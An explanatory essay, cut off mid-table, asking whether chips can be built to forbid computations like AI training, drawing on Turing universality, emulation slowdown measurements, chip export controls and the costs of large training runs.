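# Can hardware forbid a computation that general-purpose machines can emulate?

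## What would it mean for hardware to forbid a computation?

A computer chip does arithmetic and logic on numbers in memory. Most of the chips people own are programmable, so the same circuits can add up a spreadsheet or play a film, depending on the program. This makes it hard to restrict a chip to some jobs and not others. Governments have wanted such restrictions on supercomputers, encryption and now the chips that train artificial intelligence. Manufacturers have wanted them too, usually so that they can sell a cheaper version of a product without undercutting the expensive one. Whether hardware can enforce these restrictions depends on what "forbid" means.

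### General-purpose machines, fixed-function devices and accelerators

A general-purpose machine, such as a laptop, can run any program its memory and time allow. A fixed-function device has circuits that perform one computation and cannot be reprogrammed for another. One recent example is the HC1, a chip from the Canadian startup Taalas with a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its wiring. It can run only that model, according to Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic notes two adjustable parts: the length of text the model can take in, and small add-on sets of numbers that tune its behaviour. The HC1 cannot do a laptop's work, but even a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, can run a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, though very slowly.

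Designers give up the flexibility of an ordinary processor mostly to save energy. Before such a processor adds two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it, check that earlier instructions have finished with the data, and carry the numbers to the adder and the answer back. *Hardware Specialization* (2025), a lecture from a Stanford parallel-computing course, gives rules of thumb for the savings. Compared with good code on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip does about ten times as much work per watt. A fixed-function chip can reach 100 to 1,000 times as much, at least for jobs without floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point, which AI uses heavily), but designing one costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

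An accelerator sits in between. It is a chip built to do many similar arithmetic operations at once. A familiar example is the graphics processing unit (GPU). To draw a frame of a game, a GPU runs the same short program for hundreds of thousands of pixels. It also turns and scales objects by multiplying their coordinates by small matrices, which are grids of numbers.

A chipmaker might want its graphics chip to render games but not train AI models. The history of the GPU suggests this would be difficult. In 2003 two research groups independently found ways to solve general problems in linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, faster on graphics chips than on ordinary processors. Programmers at the time had to express such a problem as a drawing task, entering numbers as surface textures and reading the answers as pixels. Nvidia's CUDA software, launched in 2006, let them program the chip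 without this workaround.

Work can also move the other way, from the graphics chip to the ordinary processor, by emulation, in which software on one machine reproduces the behaviour of another machine or a missing component. Windows includes a program called WARP that does a graphics card's job on the main processor. Microsoft published timings for the game *Crysis* at its lowest settings, on hardware from the Windows 7 era. An eight-core processor managed 7.36 frames a second and an Nvidia 8800 GTS card 84.80, a slowdown factor of about 11.5. The slowdown factor is how many times longer a job takes on the emulating or restricted machine than on hardware suited to it. The processor was faster than Intel's built-in graphics chip, which reached 5.17 frames a second. In Microsoft's wider tests, most of WARP's pictures looked almost identical to those from graphics hardware.

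### Training, inference and matrix multiplication

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation involved is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as an addition or multiplication.

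Nearly all of those operations are part of matrix multiplications. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a deep-learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Multiplying a matrix of N rows and P columns by one of P rows and M columns gives N × M numbers, each of which takes P multiplications and about P additions, so the whole product takes about 2NPM FLOP. In inference, N is the number of tokens and P × M is the number of weights in the matrix, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per weight.

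Training begins with the same matrix multiplication as inference. A second multiplication of the same size computes how a small change in each weight would have changed the model's error, and a third computes how a small change in the inputs would have changed it. This is why *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives the rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. Training therefore uses the same arithmetic as inference, but three times as much per token and over far more tokens, so a chip designer has no special training operation to leave out.

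Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens requires 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²², FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so a single H100 would take about a year and a half if it never waited for data.

In practice, chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model, on Nvidia's V100. Matrix multiplications accounted for 99.80% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. The rest went to operations that need hardly any arithmetic and spend most of their time moving numbers to and from memory.

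### Why the question arises for AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. Congress has been considering remedies inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that three such bills were in contention for the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where advanced chips are. The semiconductor industry's trade group had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it.

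A regulator who knows where a chip is still knows little about what it is computing. Ma and Forzani (2026) start from this problem in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They argue that a cap fixed at the factory prevents anybody from running frontier AI on the chip, and that a kill switch also stops the chip's harmless work. They want finer control, using circuits that slow AI work while the chip is running. In their simulations, cutting a single on-chip resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. They leave detecting dangerous behaviour to others.

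### Four senses of "forbid"

If the maker of the games chip announces that it "cannot train AI models", the announcement could mean four quite different things.

Forbidding a computation could mean building a chip that no program could make perform it. The HC1 is incapable in this sense of running a rival's model. To make the games chip incapable in the same way, its maker would have to fix the circuits to a set list of drawing steps, as the makers of early graphics hardware did, and game developers would lose the short programs that modern graphics depend on. It is also harder than it sounds to be sure that a chip is incapable of a computation. In 1987, for example, programmers ran Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die on a grid, on a blitter, a circuit for copying blocks of an image.

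Forbidding a computation could also mean that the chip can train a model, but too slowly or expensively to matter. For example, most of the H100's speed comes from special matrix units. According to Stanford's figures, it can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on those units and 134 trillion on its ordinary ones. A similar chip without matrix units could still multiply matrices, but its peak speed would be about 7.4 times lower, so the year and a half would become eleven years. Whether that counts as forbidding anything depends on how long the user can wait and how many chips the user can buy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that buyers could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. Another approach is to slow the links between chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)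 found no published analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

A third possibility is refusal. The chip is capable of the unwanted job, but a feature called a limiter detects the job and stops it or slows it drastically. The limiter needs a reliable sign of the job, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests power draw and memory traffic as candidates. Finding such a sign is difficult for the games chip because a game and a training run both consist of large amounts of parallel arithmetic.

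The last is authorisation, where the chip runs only what some authority has approved. This kind of allow-list blocks any new program until it is approved, whereas a limiter lets it run unless it looks like the forbidden job. The games chip would then play approved games but block a student's home-made game along with the training run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which AI chips would work only with a valid licence.

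Incapacity and cost are properties of the circuits themselves. Refusal and authorisation put a check in front of circuits that could do the job at full speed, so anyone who defeats the check can run the job at that speed. A restriction can combine these senses. For example, a limiter that slows a job instead of stopping it relies first on detection and then on cost.

### Results, algorithms and operations

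A ban may also target a result, an algorithm or an operation. A result is what the computation produces, such as a finished picture from a game or a model that can design a weapon. An algorithm is one particular procedure for getting the result. An operation is an elementary step that many procedures share, such as multiplying two matrices.

Regulators nearly always care about results, which are the hardest of these for a chip to detect, because its circuits process numbers and the same numbers could belong to a weather forecast. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a similar problem with models that might carry out banned research. Because a model's capabilities are hard to verify, it proposes an allow-list of approved models instead.

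Banning an algorithm gives the designer something more definite to look for, but it leaves other ways to compute the same result. WARP draws the same *Crysis* scene as the graphics card without using any of the card's circuits, so a rule against rendering on graphics hardware would not have prevented WARP from drawing it.

Operations are the easiest to count and to restrict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips track the FLOP they perform and shut down at a threshold. But a FLOP spent rendering a game is the same as a FLOP spent on a language model, so a strict enough limit would affect games too. Restricting operations might also slow training less than the designer hoped. If the proportions in BERT's running time held for the chip without matrix units, only 61% of the job would run 7.4 times slower and the rest would run as before, so the whole job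 would take about 4.9 times as long. This figure is rough because it uses measurements from an older chip, but the overall slowdown would clearly be less than 7.4 times.

### Doctorow's claim

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that "we don't know how to build the general purpose computer" that runs every program except those that somebody dislikes, outlaws or loses money on. He compared wheels with cars. A parliament can ban hands-free phones from cars, because the phone is a feature that can be removed and leave a working car, but nobody can make a wheel that is useful to everyone except bank robbers. Doctorow said that lawmakers think of a program as a feature of the computer, like the phone, so "a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds to them like a modest request.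 He said they get a complete computer with spyware that overrules its owner.

This argument is mainly about refusal. Doctorow accepts that companies can build an approximation, but he expects it to fail. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) explains that the hidden check works only while its workings stay secret, and once one skilled attacker extracts the secret, everybody can have it. He is more careful about authorisation than his slogan suggests. The 2012 talk cites Apple's iOS, which runs only code that Apple has approved, as an existing example of "lockdown". His main complaint there is that someone other than the owner holds the keys, though he also doubts that such locks stop determined people.

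He mostly sets aside machines that simply lack the capacity for a computation. He remarks that nobody worries about whether a blender could run a dishwashing program, and the HC1 is like the blender in this respect. His claim is about machines that stay general-purpose, and it describes the state of engineering. The abstract of the talk, reproduced in Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video*, refers to "no known general-purpose computer" of the desired kind. That is weaker than a proof of impossibility, even if the talk's mention of "Turing complete" machines alludes to such a proof in Alan Turing's work on the universal machine.

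The claim does not address how long the computation takes. Doctorow drew his lessons from the copyright wars, which he regarded as a minor skirmish before larger fights over self-driving cars, 3D printers and radios run by software. Copying a song a thousand times more slowly is a nuisance at most, because the job normally takes a moment and a single copy can supply the world. A slowdown matters much more for a training run that already occupies one of the fastest chips on sale for a year and a half.

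## What does universality prove, and what does it leave open?

The proof behind Doctorow's "Turing complete" remark is in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), written before anyone had built an electronic computer. Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable, so he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. He arrived at one by thinking about a person doing sums on squared paper.

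### Turing's universal machine

A Turing machine has a tape marked off into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules controls it. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. One of Turing's examples prints 0 1 0 1 for ever, leaving a blank square after each figure:

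| State | Scans | Prints | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | right | 1 |

Turing then turned the table into a string of letters. He wrote a state as D followed by As (DA for state 1, DAA for state 2) and a symbol as D followed by Cs (D for a blank, DC for 0, DCC for 1). The top row becomes DADDCRDAA, which means that in state 1, scanning a blank, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2. Replacing each letter with a digit and joining the rows gives 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, a number that encodes the whole machine as data.

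The universal machine is a Turing machine whose own table never changes. Its tape begins with the description of some other machine, and after the description it keeps a running record of what that machine's tape and state would be at each step. It works in a cycle:

1. It finds the imitated machine's current state and scanned symbol in the latest record.
2. It goes back through the description, comparing letter by letter, until it reaches the rule for that state and symbol.
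3. It marks the parts of the rule that give the symbol to print, the move and the next state.
4. If the rule prints a 0 or a 1, it prints that figure as output.
5. It writes a new record with the changes made, and starts again.

Given a description of the 0 1 0 1 machine, the universal machine finds state 1 and a blank, matches them to the top row, prints 0, and writes a record showing a 0 on the tape and the described machine in state 2. With a different description on its tape, the same universal machine would do a different job.

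The universality result proves that one machine can imitate every Turing machine. The further claim that Turing machines cover everything a person or device could compute is not a theorem, and Turing admitted that the arguments for it are "appeals to intuition". The question about chips hardly depends on that claim, because a digital chip's next state follows from its present state and its inputs. In principle, anybody can write the chip's behaviour as a table of rules and give the table to a universal machine.

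### How little a universal machine needs

Suppose a device can add, subtract, and jump to another instruction depending on a result, but has no multiplier. To multiply 13 by 11, it sets a total to 0 and a counter to 11. It then adds 13 to the total, subtracts 1 from the counter, and jumps back to the addition unless the counter has reached 0. After 11 rounds, the total is 143.

Mazonka and Kolodin (2011), in *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq*, use a faster method. They double one number while halving the other and dropping any remainder, and they add the doubled number to the total whenever the halved one is odd:

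| Doubled | Halved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 (odd) | 13 |
| 26 | 5 (odd) | 39 |
| 52 | 2 (even) | 39 |
| 104 | 1 (odd) | 143 |

Multiplying by 11 this way takes four rounds instead of 11, and multiplying by 5,029 would take 13 instead of 5,029. The halving needs no special circuit either, because a program can halve a number by doubling and subtracting. On an ordinary PC, a test program that did little except multiply and take remainders ran in 0.15 seconds with the processor's built-in instructions and 7.8 seconds with software versions of them, 52 times as long.

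Mazonka and Kolodin built a computer with only one instruction, called Subleq. It subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another, then jumps to a given place in the program if the result is zero or less. Programs build all other operations from this instruction. Subtracting a cell from itself clears it, and because the result is always zero, this also works as an unconditional jump. To add a to b, the program subtracts a from a cell holding zero, which leaves −a, and then subtracts −a from b. Mazonka and Kolodin fitted 28 of these processors on a programmable chip that cost about $30.

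Theorists usually prove that a machine like this is universal by showing that it can imitate something already known to be universal. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) does this for a restricted version of Subleq by showing that any program for the Minsky machine can be translated into it. The Minsky machine is a universal model with two instructions: add 1 to a number, or subtract 1 from it, jumping to another instruction instead if the number is zero. The translation replaces each addition with one Subleq instruction and each subtraction with five. *An All-Optical General-Purpose CPU and Optical Computer Architecture* (2024) describes a Subleq variant that can run instructions for RISC-V, a standard processor design, through a translation layer.

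A universal machine does not even need subtraction. *Bit Copying* (2009) shows that copying single bits is enough, without logical operations such as AND and OR, because a program can copy bits into its own later instructions and so change what it does next. A chip designer therefore cannot expect to prevent a computation by leaving out the instructions it normally uses.

### Universality by accident

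Some systems are universal although nobody designed them to be. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, showed that two players of the card game Magic: The Gathering, with tournament-legal decks, can reach a position in which every later move is forced and the moves carry out a Turing machine's computation. The first player wins if and only if that machine eventually stops. Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, showed something similar for Riftbound, a card game that first went on sale in August 2025. Their construction can run a universal machine with seven states and four symbols within a single turn.

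*Turing Completeness of GNU find* (Oka, 2026) proves that a common version of find, the standard command for locating files, is universal when combined with mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The proof uses features released in 2005, so the combination had been universal for about two decades. With a feature added in 2022, find is universal on its own. This matters for computer security because a system stripped down to these two harmless-looking commands would still contain a general-purpose machine.

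Language models are another example. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model correctly apply all 1,857 rules of a small universal system. A simple outer loop feeds the model's output back to it piece by piece, so the text serves as the tape. They got the same result with untrained models with random weights, though only after training separate networks to translate the symbols in and out. They conclude that language models are already universal before training, and that training makes them easier to program.

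This complicates the case of the HC1, the chip with Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. If the result carried over to that model, the HC1 could in principle perform any computation, as long as other equipment stored its text and fed it back. But at 2 FLOP per weight, each token would take about 16 billion operations and might advance the emulated machine by only one small step, so almost nobody would choose to compute that way.

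### Finite memory

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but real machines have finite memory. *An All-Optical General-Purpose CPU* calls its machine "practically Turing-complete", meaning that it would be universal if its memory were infinite. Oka makes a similar assumption about storage and notes that real disks limit how many steps `find` can simulate.

Limited memory can severely restrict what a universal machine can emulate. Each of Mazonka and Kolodin's 28 processors had two kilobytes of memory. Their compiler's version of one test program did not fit, so they wrote a shorter one by hand in 83 instructions. An emulator of another processor did not fit at all, so the device could not emulate an ordinary computer even though its instruction was universal. An emulator generally needs room for its own program and for the imitated machine's memory. At 16 bits each, the weights of an 8-billion-weight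 model take up 16 gigabytes, about eight million times the memory of one of those processors.

A program can sometimes save memory by recomputing results instead of storing them. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that is about six million tape squares, ignoring constant factors, whereas the original machine might have filled a trillion. The theorem does not show that the low-memory version will finish in a reasonable time. A user can also often attach more storage, in which case a small on-chip memory slows the computation but does not prevent it.

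### How long emulation takes

Turing did not count steps, and his universal machine spends most of its time moving back and forth along the tape. In the 1960s theorists began asking how much extra time imitating another machine must take. They often studied machines with several tapes, each with its own head, because extra tapes make some computations faster without making any new ones possible.

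A one-tape machine can imitate a many-tape machine, but it may need about t² steps to reproduce t steps, and for some computations no one-tape machine can do better. Hennie and Stearns proved in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966) that a machine with two tapes can do it in about t log t steps.

Hennie and Stearns's method stores the imitated tapes as parallel tracks on one tape. A single head reads all the tracks together, so whenever an imitated head moves, the machine slides that track to bring the right symbol under its own head. Sliding the whole track every time would take up to t moves per step, or t² in all. Hennie and Stearns instead divided the track on each side of the head into zones of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more squares, with spare room in each, so that most slides disturb only the nearest zones. A slide that reaches zone i takes some constant times 2^i moves, but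 it happens at most t/2^(i−2) times in t steps, because the smaller zones have to fill up or empty first. The total for each zone is therefore proportional to t, whatever the zone's size. There are only about log₂ t zones, so the total for all of them is proportional to t log t.

Theorists consider this slowdown small because log t grows very slowly. For the training run of 4.8 × 10²² FLOP described earlier, counting each FLOP as a step, log₂ t is only about 75. A 75-fold slowdown would still ruin most training schedules. Real processors avoid much of this slowdown because they can access any memory address directly, without sliding data.

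The larger problem in applying the theorem to chips is the constant in front of t log t, which depends on the machine being emulated and has no limit set in advance by the theorem. An accelerator with 10,000 multipliers may be 10,000 times faster on suitable work than a processor with one, and the constant includes that factor. Emulation bounds of this kind show that the slowdown grows only slowly as jobs get longer, but the actual slowdown for a given pair of chips has to be measured.

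### What a time limit rules out

Even if any machine can imitate any other with a modest slowdown, a fixed deadline can put some problems out of reach. Hennie and Stearns used their fast imitation method to prove this, improving an earlier result by Hartmanis and Stearns that is now called the time hierarchy theorem. Let T(n) and U(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n. If U grows faster than T log T, then, under mild technical conditions, some problem is solvable within U but not within T. For example, a machine allowed n² steps can solve a problem that no machine can solve in n^1.5 steps.

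The proof builds a machine, D, that disagrees with every fast machine on some input. D treats its input as the number of a two-tape machine, imitates that machine on the same input, and gives the opposite answer. A clock stops D after U(n) steps, so D stays within the larger limit. Suppose some machine could solve D's problem within T(n) steps. By the imitation result, a two-tape machine could solve it in about T log T steps. Adding zeros to the front of that two-tape machine's number makes the input longer without changing which machine it refers to. On a long enough input, D finishes the imitation before its clock runs out and gives the opposite answer. The two-tape machine therefore fails to solve D's problem, so no machine can solve it within T(n) steps. The proof relies on universality because D has to imitate the other machines in order to disagree with them.

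The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that a time limit rules out some problems, but the problem it constructs is artificial, and connecting the theorem to problems people care about is difficult. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, makes that connection for a problem from program analysis: whether a system with a finite set of control states and a stack, the kind of memory programs use for nested function calls, can get from one state to another. Majumdar shows that a fast enough algorithm would let machines solve problems faster than the theorem allows, so on multitape machines the time must grow at least roughly as the square of the input's size.

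Majumdar notes that very few proofs like this exist for problems with reasonably fast algorithms. Researchers have more often argued that a problem is slow to solve by assuming an unproved hypothesis, and some of those arguments no longer hold because the exponential time hypothesis was refuted. None of the proved bounds that Majumdar lists concerns training a neural network. A regulator who slows a chip down can be sure that some computations won't finish by the deadline, but has no theorem showing that training a useful model is one of them.

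A similar hierarchy exists for language models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers, the usual design for language models, can solve additional problems when any reasonable limit of r(n) steps, with r(n) at least n, is raised to r(n)^(1+ε) for any ε > 0. A cap on the number of tokens a model may generate therefore excludes some computations, even though the model might be universal without the cap.

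### Machines that are not universal

Some machines, such as finite automata, are provably not universal. A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right and has a fixed number of states and no tape. It cannot check whether brackets match when the nesting may be arbitrarily deep. Suppose an automaton with 100 states is given strings of 1 to 101 opening brackets. At least two of those strings must leave it in the same state, say the ones with 40 and 73 brackets. If 40 closing brackets follow, the automaton has to give the same answer in both cases, but only the first string is balanced. An automaton with more states could handle deeper nesting, but it would still fail at some depth.

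Strictly speaking, a laptop is a finite automaton too, because with m bits of memory it can be in at most 2^m states. Even the two-kilobyte Subleq processor has 16,384 bits, and 2^16,384 has nearly 5,000 digits, so the limit on states rarely stops a real program. A laptop differs from a vending machine in that its memory is large and its user can fill it with new instructions.

A fixed circuit without memory or feedback is more limited in another way, because signals pass through it once, from a set number of input wires to the output. A circuit with 64 inputs cannot determine whether a string of 65 bits contains an odd number of 1s, because it receives no input from at least one bit, and flipping that bit changes the right answer. A finite automaton can do this for strings of any length by switching between two states, "odd so far" and "even so far".

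Making the circuit wider for longer inputs does not necessarily help if its depth stays the same. Le and colleagues cite a proof that, under theorists' assumptions about transformers, those with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this odd-or-even problem in a single pass. Letting the transformer write down intermediate results and read them back removes this limit, and with enough steps it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. So a maker who wants a chip to be incapable of general computation has to consider the loop and memory around the circuit as well as the circuit itself.

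### The argument against hardware bans

The objection that general-purpose machines defeat hardware bans rests on four premises:

1. The device is universal.
2. A universal machine can emulate any other machine.
3. The emulation is affordable.
4. The user may load any program.

If all of these hold, the user can load an emulator for whatever the chip lacks and run the forbidden computation. The argument is valid, but it applies to a given device only if every premise is true of that device. Theory supports only the claim that a universal machine can emulate any other, and real machines can do this only with enough memory.

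A device's circuits and memory determine whether it is universal. A chip wired only to mine one cryptocurrency is not. Universality is easy to misjudge, as `find` and the card games show, and the answer can depend on what counts as part of the device. The HC1 alone cannot store an unlimited tape. It might count as universal with a computer feeding its output back to it, though that computer could probably do the work faster without the HC1.

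Whether emulation is practical depends on the job and the user's budget as well as on the device. If training slowed by the factor of 52 that Mazonka and Kolodin measured for multiplication, the year and a half on an H100 would become about 80 years. More machines might shorten that, and a better algorithm might avoid the slow operation, but neither follows from universality.

The freedom to load any program depends on who controls the device. Turing's construction does not check the description on the tape, whereas an iPhone runs only code that Apple has approved, although its processor is as universal as a laptop's. Accidental universality helps the objector somewhat, because if an approved program can follow instructions in its input, whoever supplies the input is in effect loading a program. An allow-list containing only find and mkdir would have this weakness. However, a computation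 run this way would probably be very slow, so the objector would then have to show that it was practical.

The ways of forbidding a computation described earlier target different premises. An incapable chip is not universal, and raising the resources that emulation requires makes it impractical. Authorisation and refusal both take away the freedom to run any program, but refusal also requires the chip to recognise which programs to stop. Turing's paper gave an early reason to doubt that a chip can always do this. He proved that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. Rice's theorem later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

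## How slow must emulation be before it amounts to a ban?

Software on a universal machine can stand in for missing hardware, but it may take so long that nobody would bother. The slowdown factor, which here compares equal numbers of restricted and suitable machines, measures the delay. A factor of 1 means no loss, and a factor below 1 means that the emulation is faster than the real thing. The running time is then:

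time = (operations × slowdown factor) ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)

Useful speed is the rate a chip sustains on a real job, which is lower than its peak. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. With no slowdown, the run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴), or 8.3 million seconds, which is 96 days. If a restriction slows the chips, the developer can either wait longer or add chips to finish in the same 96 days:

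| Slowdown factor | Time on 30,000 chips | Chips to finish in 96 days | Power for those chips | Electricity for the run | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 days | 30,000 | 33 MW | 76 GWh | $190 million |
| 5 | 16 months | 150,000 | 165 MW | 380 GWh | $950 million |
| 100 | 26 years | 3 million | 3.3 GW | 7,600 GWh | $19 billion |
| 1,000 | 264 years | 30 million | 33 GW | 76,000 GWh | $190 billion |

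The power column uses 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. This is based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and drew 1.9 gigawatts to run them. The rent column uses $2.74 per chip-hour, the October 2026 transaction price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Electricity and rent are the same whether the developer waits or adds chips, because the total number of chip-hours is the same. The table assumes that a restricted chip costs as much to run as an unrestricted one and that extra chips divide the work perfectly. Real chips lose time exchanging data, so the larger fleets would need even more chips.

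A fivefold slowdown is expensive but manageable. At 100-fold, the developer needs twice the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site, expected to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, would be big enough. At 1,000-fold, the developer needs more AI chips than the world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then and that about 16 million were in operation.

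### Why the same factor stops one job and not another

Suppose encrypting a message takes a million operations on a processor that does a billion a second. The job takes a millisecond. A slowdown of 1,000 turns that into one second, which the sender would hardly notice. A slowdown of a million turns it into about 17 minutes, which someone with an important secret might still put up with.

The formula can be turned round to give the largest slowdown a user can tolerate:

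tolerable slowdown = (deadline × number of chips × useful speed per chip) ÷ operations

A sender willing to wait a minute can tolerate a 60,000-fold slowdown, while a developer with 30,000 chips and a year to finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run can tolerate only a 3.8-fold one. The tolerable slowdown also depends on the number of chips. Over the same year, the owner of 1.5 million chips could absorb a slowdown of about 190-fold, and someone with all 16 million chips in operation could absorb about 2,000-fold. A restriction that makes emulation 100 times slower therefore stops the owner of 30,000 chips, but the owner of the largest data centre can get past it at great expense.

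### Running one processor's programs on another

The factors in the table are round numbers. Measured ones depend a great deal on what is emulating what.

The most familiar case is running programs written for one kind of processor on another. Chen, McGowan and Franz (2026), in *ElevatorII*, tested this with the x86 instructions used by most PCs on a 64-core server processor with the Arm design. They used 11 programs from a standard benchmark suite, among them a chess engine, a database and a compiler. They compared three translators with the same programs compiled directly for Arm:

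| Method | Total time (seconds) | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled for Arm | 3,550 | 1 |
| ElevatorII | 8,816 | 2.48 |
| Box64 | 8,993 | 2.53 |
| QEMU | 45,108 | 12.70 |

A translator replaces each x86 instruction with Arm instructions that have the same effect. This takes several instructions where one would do, partly because x86 arithmetic has side effects. A subtraction, for example, also sets one-bit flags that record facts such as whether the result was zero. Later instructions might read those flags, so a simple translator computes them all each time. A better translator looks ahead and skips the flags that nothing reads. Jumps add further delay when the program computes the address of its next instruction as it runs, because the translator then has to look up where the translated version of that instruction is.

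Box64 and QEMU translate a program while it runs. ElevatorII translates everything beforehand, and its output is 51 times the size of ordinary compiled code. Its factor of 2.48 somewhat understates the slowdown, because Chen and colleagues tuned the translation using runs of the programs on the same inputs that they later timed. Without that tuning, the factor was 3.40. The factor also varied by program, from 1.4 for the chess engine to 6.9 for a network simulator.

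QEMU slowed programs by a factor of nearly 13 when emulating an x86 processor, while other software already did it with a slowdown of 2.5, so measuring QEMU alone would have overstated the slowdown required. The spread was similar on an earlier version of the benchmarks, for which *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) measured average slowdowns of about 1.6 for Box64 and 7.2 to 7.7 for QEMU, with QEMU's results for single programs ranging from about 3 to 35. Emulating a whole computer, including its operating system, is slower. *A System-Level Dynamic Binary Translator using Automatically-Learned Translation Rules* (2024) measured an average slowdown of 18.7 for QEMU and reduced it to 13.8 with better translation rules. A regulator therefore can't treat a measured slowdown as a minimum, because it is only the best that somebody has managed so far.

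When one layer of emulation runs on top of another, their slowdowns multiply. Chen and colleagues also disguised parts of the database program SQLite, mainly by turning its busiest functions into code for a made-up processor and adding an interpreter to run it. Even when compiled for Arm, the disguised program took 11 times as long as the undisguised one. ElevatorII slowed it by a further factor of 3.0, for a total slowdown of about 33 times.

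### Doing matrix work without matrix units

Those tests compared one general-purpose processor with another of broadly similar speed. The closest thing to emulating an AI accelerator's matrix units is doing the same multiplications on the chip's ordinary cores.

Nvidia lists peak speeds for the H100 of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its matrix units and 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its ordinary cores. A program that had to use the ordinary cores would run up to 14.8 times slower, so the 96-day run would take nearly four years. The ordinary cores are twice as fast with 16-bit numbers, which reduces the slowdown to the factor of 7.4 mentioned earlier and the run to about two years. Both factors are ratios of peak speeds, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller, as it was in the estimate from BERT's running time.

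The gap is growing. Nvidia's newer GB300 has published speeds of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its matrix units and 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores, a ratio of 31. Removing the matrix units would slow AI training more on that chip than on the H100, but a developer could still complete the run by using ten times as many chips for three times as long.

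### When emulation beats the hardware

Leaving out a circuit does not always slow a chip down. Scientific simulations often use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. AI needs far fewer digits, so chipmakers have been giving more of the chip to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and less to 64-bit. According to *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025), Nvidia's GH200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second and 67 trillion double-precision operations. The later B200 can do 4,500 trillion and 40 trillion, so its 8-bit units are over 100 times as fast as its 64-bit units.

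The Ozaki scheme, which Ozaki and colleagues first proposed in 2012, uses the fast low-precision units to rebuild double-precision matrix products. The second version works with remainders. Suppose a machine can handle only small numbers and has to multiply 17 by 23. It divides both by 7, 8 and 9, keeps the remainders, and multiplies those:

| Divide by | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of 23 | Product | Remainder of product |
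|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 4 |

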